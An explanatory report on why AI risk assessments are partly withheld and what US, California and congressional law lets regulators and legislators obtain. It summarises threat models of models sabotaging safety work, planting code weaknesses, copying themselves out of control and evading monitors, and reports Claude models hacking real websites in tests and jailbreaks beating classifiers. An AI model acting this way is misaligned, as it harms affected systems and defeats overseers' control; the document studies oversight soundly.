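# Disclosing Classified or Confidential AI Risk Assessments to Legislators and Regulators

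## What is an AI risk assessment, and why is part of it withheld?

An AI risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm an AI model could cause, how likely that harm is, and how far safeguards reduce it. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Government agencies write others, about systems they build or buy and sometimes about the companies' models. These assessments are among the most direct evidence that regulators and legislators could have for overseeing the technology. But developers and agencies often withhold parts of them, because a full account of a dangerous capability can contain state secrets, commercial secrets and details that would help someone cause the harm being assessed.

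A company produces an AI risk assessment by applying its safety framework to an actual model. The framework is a corporate policy on how the company finds, judges and reduces catastrophic risks. The practice is new, and twelve AI companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company got 18%, and the best, Anthropic, got 34%. A California law, SB 53, nonetheless requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office.

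### What an assessment contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it publishes its assessments at length. The August 2026 one ran to 186 pages, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this policy, each Risk Report covers the threats the company considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify taking that risk.

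Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, shows how the parts connect. It starts from a threat model, a specific account of how harm could come about. In this case, a model with wide access inside an organisation might use that access, unprompted, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic divided this threat into six pathways, such as the model planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control.

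The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. For this threat, the relevant abilities were keeping secrets, reasoning without leaving a visible trace, and acting carefully and decisively when an opportunity arises. A high score does not by itself mean a high risk, because harm follows only if the model attempts the act and succeeds. Anthropic therefore assessed separately how likely the model was to try and how likely the company's monitoring and security were to fail if it did. Among the safeguards, screening training data makes an attempt less likely, and monitoring internal use makes success less likely.

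Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Anthropic put it at "very low, but higher than for previous models." The model was more capable than its predecessors and worked with less supervision, and the company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged the errors tolerable at this level of capability, but the processes insufficient for much more capable successors.

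The last step is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, keep it for internal use or hold it back. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The assessed model may not be intended for release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company assessed an internal model that it had no current plans to release. The company was less confident in that assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. When this happens, the conclusion depends more on expert judgement, and an overseer who receives only the test scores learns less than before.

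Stelling and colleagues describe a stricter design, taken from older high-risk industries. The developer states in advance the most risk it will accept. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection, and commits to pausing if the danger sign appears and the protection falls short. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An overseer may therefore be told that the risk is acceptable without learning how much risk the company was willing to accept.

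### System cards and incident reports

A risk assessment is easy to confuse with a system card, which is a published description of a model and its test results that a developer normally issues when it releases the model. Anthropic acknowledges that its system cards and Risk Reports have much content in common. The Risk Report adds the overall judgement of risk and the reasoning behind the decision. It appears every three to six months, regardless of when models are released, and covers some models that people outside the company cannot use. It also exists in more than one version, because the company redacts (removes) specified passages from the public copy.

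An incident report records something that has already gone wrong, and it has a much shorter deadline. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity.

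A case from 2026 shows why an overseer needs both kinds of document. During tests, Claude models with unintended internet access hacked real websites on three occasions. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, Anthropic told members of Congress that the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July. Its August Risk Report had a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic's policy allows a report to include later information but does not guarantee that this information will be complete, so a legislator could not have counted on the periodic assessment alone for a full account of the breaches.

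### Three reasons for withholding

The first reason is national security classification, by which a government restricts information because its release could damage national security. A company that holds classified information has no authority to release it. Suppose a government laboratory compares a model's hacking ability with that of a foreign intelligence service. The comparison would reveal what the government knows about that service, so the government classifies it, even if anyone can buy access to the model. A real example is US Executive Order 14409, which applies to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

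Commercial confidentiality protects trade secrets and similar information from competitors. In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic discusses experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, and a footnote there marks content it removed to protect intellectual property. Less obvious facts can also be valuable to competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that a rival who knew how a company divides its computing power between internal and public models could learn of a new training run well before release.

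Hazardous information is information that would help someone cause harm, whether or not it is classified or commercially valuable. One example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers whether highly effective universal jailbreaks were available and how the company dealt with them. A regulator needs to know that these jailbreaks exist and how fast the company blocks them. The exact wording of a jailbreak is useful mainly to attackers and to the engineers who have to block it.

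A single passage can be commercially confidential, hazardous and classified at once. For example, an assessment might describe how a company's classifier, a filter that screens requests and answers, recognises dangerous ones. A competitor could copy the design, and an attacker could plan around it. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use the same details to evade its own monitors. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose testers found universal jailbreaks. If a tester had used a classified technique, the paragraph recording the result would be classified as well.

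The overlap has a practical consequence, because each reason calls for a different remedy. A promise of confidentiality may settle the commercial worry, but it does not give the reader a security clearance, and a clearance does nothing to stop a careless office from leaking a working jailbreak. Someone who wants to pass the paragraph to a legislator has to satisfy every ground that applies. (What the law allows a company or agency to keep back on each ground is a separate question from why it would want to.)

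Embarrassment is an obvious motive for withholding material, though it is not on the list of grounds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, discusses limits on redaction that resemble those put forward by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under these limits, a developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party material, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's own policy, in force since July, lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. The policy commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists, so outsiders can count the redactions without knowing what they contain. The August 2026 report contains a redacted incident,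 as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The suspicion has a precedent. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recall that ExxonMobil's own researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. A serious counterargument is that a company required to publish every bad finding has a reason not to look for them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the related concern that a developer may prefer to say nothing about a danger it can't yet fix, because disclosure may give plaintiffs evidence. Both concerns support sharing findings with an outside reader in confidence more than they support withholding them from all outsiders.

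### Who needs the assessment, and for what

To decide whether to use a product, whether to trust its maker and what to demand of politicians, the public needs an assessment's conclusion, the kind of danger involved and a fair account of how sure the assessors are. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often put public disclosure first, because citizens, journalists and academics often identify a technology's harms first, and governments have limited resources to look for them.

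A regulator decides whether a developer has met its obligations and, where the law gives it the power, whether to order changes or seek a penalty. SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework. To make these decisions, the regulator has to know which safeguards exist, how the company tested them and what got past them, because a general assurance that they are strong is little use.

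A legislature makes law and supervises the executive, so it must decide whether existing law is adequate and whether the agencies that knew of a danger acted on it. For those decisions it needs to know the level of risk, whether it is rising or falling, and who knew what and when, but it doesn't need the text of a jailbreak. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop suggested that the structure of a risk model, meaning how one step leads to the next, may often be more useful to share than its raw numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply less well to other settings. That seems especially true for legislators, though they sometimes want more detail. The letter from Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic to publish a complete timeline of the three incidents, the results of its follow-up experiments and an outside evaluator's findings in full.

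An independent reviewer usually has no power to order anything. It judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the redactions are reasonable, so it needs nearly the whole document. When Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report in 2025, it gave all the redacted text to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and asked for comments on the redactions. METR (2026) later used non-public material to review one section of the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued in that section that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this, citing significant problems of analytical rigour. A reader who had only the company's conclusion would not have known about the dispute.

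### How findings travel

Information about the risks of a commercial product passes mainly from developer to regulator to legislature. The developer assesses its model, publishes a redacted version or a summary, and gives the regulator further information in confidence. In California, SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The regulator then tells legislators what the law permits. Detail is lost at each step, and a legislator may end up reading a regulator's summary of a company's summary. Bommasani and colleagues think that companies can share sensitive commercial information with government at little risk if the government can keep it secure.

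Legislators can also write directly to the company, as Rep. Casar and his colleagues did, but a letter from individual members does not compel an answer. They complained in their follow-up letter that Anthropic had been unwilling to provide the information they requested.

When a government body uses an AI system, such as an intelligence agency's model for analysing intercepted messages, the agency typically assesses the system itself, classifies some or all of the result, and briefs the legislative committee that oversees the agency. An inspector inside government may also examine the work, but there may be no outside regulator, and the public may receive nothing. The committee then depends on the agency it supervises for its account of the system, which puts it in a weaker position than a regulator who can compare several companies' reports.

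When a government tests a company's model, as AISI and CAISI have done, the resulting assessment can contain secrets belonging to both. The company owns the model and the secrets of its design, while the government owns the test methods and any intelligence behind them. The company may have to change its product because of a finding even though its staff lack the clearance to read the evidence behind it, and the agency may be unable to explain the finding to a legislator without exposing the company's trade secrets. Unless the two have agreed in advance who reports to the legislature, each can truthfully say that the other must provide part of the answer.

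## What can lawfully be kept from a regulator or a legislature?

In the United States, what can lawfully be withheld depends mostly on who holds the assessment and who is asking for it. A developer may refuse most requests for its own report until someone with legal power compels it to answer. A federal agency that has a copy must usually keep the commercial secrets in it from the public, but cannot use the public-records exemptions to refuse a congressional committee. Classified findings fall under separate rules, most of which come from the president rather than Congress.

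### Who may classify information

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still the basis of the classification system in 2026, allows an official to classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have original classification authority, meaning the power to classify something for the first time. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, the official must leave it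 unclassified.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A company that stamps "confidential" on a risk report is making a commercial claim, and the stamp does not classify the report.

The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation can classify information. Far more people classify derivatively, by summarising or paraphrasing material that is already classified, and their new document has to carry the old marking. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide data. If an analyst summarises a classified test of an AI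 model for a senator, even in one sentence, that summary is probably classified too.

The executive order on classification bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency that overlooked a dangerous capability therefore can't classify its test results to hide the mistake. Anyone with authorised access can challenge a marking and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Outsiders have no enforceable rights under the order, but they can request the record under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, and then ask a court to review whether the agency classified it properly.

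Harper thinks that leaving the rules to presidents has produced far too much secrecy, and she wants Congress to write them into statute. A 2024 bill, the Classification Reform for Transparency Act, contained a provision similar to her proposal for a legal definition of "damage to the national security", but Congress did not enact it. The Supreme Court has never directly decided how far Congress could go in setting such rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). The Court has said that the president's authority comes mainly from the Constitution, but it has also suggested that Congress could impose its own classification procedures.

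### When a company's assessment is classified

Suppose a developer discovers, at its own expense, that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations. No official can classify the company's report on this. Disclosure could plausibly damage national security, and infrastructure vulnerabilities are on the list of subjects that can be classified, but the company wrote the report for itself and keeps it on its own servers, so it fails the requirement that the government own, produce or control the information. The company therefore can't refuse to give the report to a regulator or a committee by calling it classified, however alarming the contents are.

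The position is less clear once the company sends a copy to an agency. The order's list of definitions does not include "control", so an agency could argue that it controls the copy in its files. That argument would not obviously apply to the original on the company's servers. The agency has a stronger claim over what it adds, such as a comparison with a foreign state's hacking tools. It can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something the separate items do not. If it combined five developers' test results in a table and the pattern exposed a weakness in military networks, it could classify the table without classifying the five reports.

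Contract work is the simplest exception. If the Defense Department pays a developer to test whether its model can plan cyberattacks, the developer produces the results for the government, and an official may classify them. If a contractor, licensee or grantee creates something that seems to need classification, it has to protect the material and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The developer's ordinary product tests remain its own unless they reuse classified material from the contract.

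The government can also classify the results of its own benchmarks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies in June 2026 to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Officials are to share these assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how its own model did. If the developer's cleared employees receive the result and repeat it in its risk report, that passage is derivatively classified, but the developer's separate tests of the same model are not.

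Findings that an allied government shares in confidence, such as results the UK's AI Security Institute passes to a US agency, count as foreign government information. Under the 2009 order, unauthorised disclosure of such information is presumed to damage national security.

Nuclear information is the exception, because restrictions on it can apply even to a company with no government ties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who owns the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without any official's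 decision. The 2009 order leaves Restricted Data to be governed by the Act.

Under the Act's wording, an AI developer could create Restricted Data even if neither its staff nor its model had access to a government secret. If staff asked the model for help with a warhead, to test whether it would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it gave a correct answer that nobody had published, the transcript could qualify. Courts have barely examined whether the government may restrict privately created information in this way. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer said he had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeal court ruled on the question. A developer therefore has good reason to leave such tests to the Department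 of Energy, but its own risk assessment might then record little more than that the department ran them.

### Commercial secrets in an agency's files

Most of what a developer wants to protect is not classified, so the usual question is what happens to a trade secret once an agency has it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. It does not apply to private companies or to Congress, so the public cannot use it to get a report that the developer has never shared.

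Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. Many courts used to require proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's internal safety test would often meet that standard, whether or not the results are favourable. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee disclosure harming an interest that the exemption protects, so requesters can challenge a refusal on that ground.

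An exemption lets an agency withhold a record, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information unless the law authorises them to. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison, and loss of the job. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this prohibition covers at least as much information as Exemption 4. An official who thinks the public should see a developer's confidential test results therefore can't simply release them. The Act doesn't bind the company, which remains free to publish its own secrets.

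No general exemption covers hazardous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State asked for maps showing how far an explosion at a naval munitions depot would spread. The Navy relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules, which courts had stretched to cover security-sensitive material. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covered only matters such as employee relations, and so did not cover the maps. An agency that holds a working jailbreak therefore needs another ground for withholding it from the public, such as commercial confidentiality, classification or a separate statute. Finding one will usually be easy if a company supplied the jailbreak in confidence, but harder if the agency's own testers wrote it, because the agency did not obtain it from anyone.

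State AI laws and the EU's AI Act have confidentiality clauses of their own.

### Committees and individual members

FOIA also provides, in 5 U.S.C. 552(d), that it is "not authority to withhold information from Congress". An agency therefore can't refuse a committee's request by citing Exemption 4 or any other FOIA exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* explains that other law, such as executive privilege, may still protect the information.

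Congressional committees can usually obtain trade secrets without much legal difficulty. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), Ashland Oil tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's data on natural gas reserves. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the transfer because it would not assume that the subcommittee would leak the data to competitors.

The word "Congress" has caused more disagreement. The executive branch reads it as each house and its committees, and generally treats a request from an individual member like one from the public. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), which, as the Congressional Research Service notes, extended the provision to individual members. Within months, the FTC asked the Department of Justice (1980) whether it could keep refusing requests from individual members. The Department of Justice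 later called the court's reading "aberrational" and told agencies to apply the provision only to a house or its committees, even when a member is plainly acting in an official capacity. It reasoned that Congress customarily acts through its houses, leaders, committees and chairs, and not through members as such.

The department's argument has some force, because a developer that sends trade secrets to a regulator would reasonably worry if each of the 535 voting members of Congress could demand a copy. But the rule works against the minority party, which chairs no committees. During Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, the senior minority member of the relevant committee asked for records of his White House work that the chairman had declined to request. The Department of Justice said that only the chairman could request such presidential records for the committee, unless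 the committee had delegated that authority.

Adding "or any member thereof" after "Congress" in the text would settle the FOIA dispute. *Turning transparency into secrecy*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, recommends this change. The House passed that wording in December 2021 as part of the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which did not become law. An older statute lets any seven members of the main House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. Whether they can enforce the request in court remains unsettled, because the Supreme Court vacated a ruling in the members' favour in 2023 after they withdrew their suit.

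### Access to classified findings

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because their office gives them access to classified information. Representatives, but not senators, must swear a secrecy oath once in each Congress before they see any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). To see a particular document, a member must also have a "need to know", which the 2009 order defines as a determination made within the executive branch. In practice, an agency often helps decide which legislators may examine its work.

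Staff generally need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement to see classified information. Few members could evaluate a technical AI report without their help. Each representative may have no more than two cleared personal staff, and neither may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for intelligence from especially protected sources and methods. Senators normally get two as well, or three if they sit on certain committees. If the National Security Agency (NSA) put a cyber benchmark in that category, a representative outside the relevant committees would have to read the result without help from personal staff. Committee staff are in a better position because the chair decides which of their posts need clearances.

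Congress's two intelligence committees get the most information. By statute, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes as a weakness that each intelligence agency decides which of its own activities are significant enough to report. The agency then generally has 14 days to notify the committees. An agency that saw a worrying test of an AI model as routine technical work might never notify them.

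For other members, access depends on the committee that holds the material. The House intelligence committee may give an outside member full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing, and it can forbid notes and exclude the member's staff. It may also limit access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee has more generous rules, which are meant to ensure access for any representative with a need to know.

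The president can restrict notice further for covert action, meaning an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the United States intends to hide its role. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may notify only the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must explain the restriction, and after 180 days must either give all members of the intelligence committees access to the authorisation or explain why access has to stay limited.

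An AI risk assessment would fall under this rule only if it formed part of a covert action, such as a secret operation that used a model to disable a foreign network, so a classified benchmark of a commercial model would not qualify. Agencies sometimes brief only the four intelligence committee leaders, known as the Four Corners, on other sensitive activities, but this is a custom that no statute requires.

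### Subpoenas and executive privilege

A private company must answer a congressional subpoena but not a request, even one from a committee chair. A committee, but not an individual member, may issue a subpoena on a subject within its jurisdiction if the subpoena has a valid legislative purpose, and Congress could clearly legislate on the safety of AI models. Many House committees let their chairs issue subpoenas alone, while some committees need a vote or the minority's agreement.

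Commercial secrecy is not by itself a defence against a congressional subpoena. A company can object that a demand is too broad or falls outside the committee's authority, and it can ask for confidential handling, which committees often grant. If it refuses to comply, the committee's chamber can refer the case for criminal prosecution, and the Senate can also sue the company to enforce the subpoena. In 2016 the Senate sued the chief executive of Backpage, an advertising site under investigation for sex trafficking, and a federal judge ordered him to produce documents. These remedies are slow, and a model may be obsolete before a court rules on whether its risk assessment must be disclosed.

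Executive privilege is the president's claim to keep certain communications and deliberations within the executive branch confidential. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) but held that it is not absolute. A company can't invoke it to withhold its own report. It might protect advisers' memos to the president on whether to restrict a model, but it is a weak basis for withholding a test score. When a president does assert it, a committee has little leverage, because the Justice Department is reluctant to prosecute officials who follow the president's instructions. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a gun-trafficking operation, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute him.

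The executive branch can also intervene when a company is willing to cooperate. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit declined to hold that either branch automatically won and pressed them to negotiate over a limited inspection of the records. A developer that held a classified government assessment of its model could be in much the same position.

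### What a legislator may reveal

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress cannot be prosecuted or sued for their legislative acts, which include floor speeches and statements in hearings. The leading case arose in 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its public record. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court held that the clause does not protect press releases or newsletters either. A senator therefore could not be sued for reading a developer's trade secrets into the record, but might be sued for posting them online.

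The clause does not prevent a chamber from punishing its own members, and both houses have ethics committees that can investigate leaks of intelligence. Each house's intelligence committee may also vote to release classified information in the public interest, but must then notify the president. If the president objects within five days, the full chamber may decide. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2023 that the House had apparently used this procedure once, in 2018, for a memo by the committee's chairman about surveillance during the 2016 election. President Trump declassified the memo, so the full House never voted.

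Committees normally negotiate with the executive branch instead, which can take a long time. Congress completed its joint inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 the following year, but 28 pages stayed classified until 2016. A delay that long would make a finding about an AI model useless to anyone trying to regulate the model.

### One cyber evaluation and three requests

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model against simulated corporate networks. Its report gives the success rates, describes the developer's testing software, and includes a working attack on a widely used product. The developer wrote the report for its own use, so it is unclassified. The NSA has separately run its classified benchmark on the model. The FTC, the chair of a House committee with jurisdiction over commerce, and a representative with no relevant committee seat all ask for the results.

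| Who asks | The developer's report | The NSA's result |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | The full report, by compulsory order if the inquiry falls within its powers | Only if the NSA shares it with cleared staff who need to know |
| Committee chair | The full report, by subpoena to the developer or official request to the FTC | By negotiation with the NSA, or a subpoena that the president may resist |
| Single member | Whatever the developer volunteers, or a redacted copy from the FTC | Only if the NSA or a committee holding it grants access |

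The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions in writing, but only for purposes within its remit, such as investigating whether a developer deceived customers about a model's safety. A body without these powers, like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, needs the developer's agreement. The June 2026 order doesn't change this, because its framework for government access to models is voluntary.

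If the FTC already has the report, the chair may get it fastest from there. The commission can't withhold it from the committee under Exemption 4, but by statute it must notify the developer when a committee asks for material the developer marked confidential. The developer can't block the disclosure, but it can ask the committee to accept a copy without the working attack or to store the attack securely. For the NSA's result, the chair would probably do better to work with the House intelligence committee, which already has secure facilities and cleared staff.

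The single member could write to the developer, but it might politely refuse, much as Anthropic did when Representative Casar and his colleagues asked about its hacking incidents. The FTC would probably process the member's request under FOIA and remove the testing software and the attack from what it releases. The member could sue and cite *Murphy*, though a court might take years to decide. Persuading the chair to make the request would be faster, if the two are on good terms.

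## What must developers report about commercial models in the United States?

As of December 2026, California has the only law in force in the United States that imposes a standing duty to report on the risks of commercial AI models. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. State officials may share the incident reports with legislators, but the law does not expressly allow them to share the internal-use summaries. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

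### Who SB 53 covers

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

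Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but only large developers face the Act's civil penalties.

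The Act covers assessments of catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act would not require a developer to tell anyone that its model could disrupt one hospital and injure ten patients, because that risk falls below the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

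### What a developer has to publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of internal use. The Act does not set standards for any of these subjects. However, a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. This gives companies some reason to promise little, or to keep the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised, which is hard to violate.

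The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in its system card.

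Under the Act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. A model used only inside the company therefore requires no transparency report, even if staff rely on it heavily. Giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing does not require one either.

The developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

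The Act does not specify who may ask to see that text. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a September hearing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would presumably have to use general investigative powers or seek the text as evidence in a lawsuit.

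### What goes to the state in confidence

The Act requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office in writing, and it does not need the Office's consent.

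The Act does not specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could send ten pages of test results or a paragraph concluding that the risk is low. The main legal restraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers both public and non-public statements, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer that carried out no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and the Act requires it to follow that framework. If it promised quarterly assessments and skipped one, it would breach the Act.

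Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The summaries, incident reports and certain employee reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to the federal FOIA. The Legislature explained in the Act that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That explanation does not mention trade secrets, although the Act protects them elsewhere.

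Incident reports also go to the Office. Critical safety incidents fall into four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) without authority, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

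Within 15 days of discovering the incident, the developer must give the Office the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That warning need not go to the Office, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads the Act as still requiring a report to the Office within 15 days. Trade groups objected that a company might not know all the facts by then. The Act lets developers amend their reports later, which largely addresses this objection.

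A serious event can fall outside these categories. An intrusion alone does not qualify, so Anthropic would have had to report its models' hacking of real websites only if the hacking caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the models had deceived the company in the way the last category describes. Amendments in September 2025 narrowed some of the categories to events that actually cause harm.

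### What the Legislature may see

Section 22757.13(e) of California's Business and Professions Code, the main route from the Office to legislators, allows the Attorney General or the Office to send critical incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They may also send reports from covered employees, the staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. These employees can warn the Attorney General of a serious danger or a breach of the Act.

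Before sending a report, the officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. Even a serious risk does not automatically prevent them from sharing the report. The Act does not require them to share anything, explain a refusal or tell legislators that a report exists. It also sets no rules for how the Legislature must protect a report it receives, which may make cautious officials less willing to send one.

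The power does not extend to the internal-use summaries. Subdivision (e) lists only incident reports and employee reports, while the next subdivision, on public records, also lists the internal-use assessments. The omission therefore looks deliberate. The rule limiting the summaries to staff with a specific need to know supports this reading.

However, the Act does not expressly forbid the Legislature from seeing a summary. The public-records exemption stops members of the public from demanding one, but a legislative committee is in a different position. A committee could ask the Office or the developer for a summary and, if refused, try to use its investigative powers. The Act provides no procedure for this, and the Office could reasonably argue that the need-to-know rule prevents it from sharing a summary.

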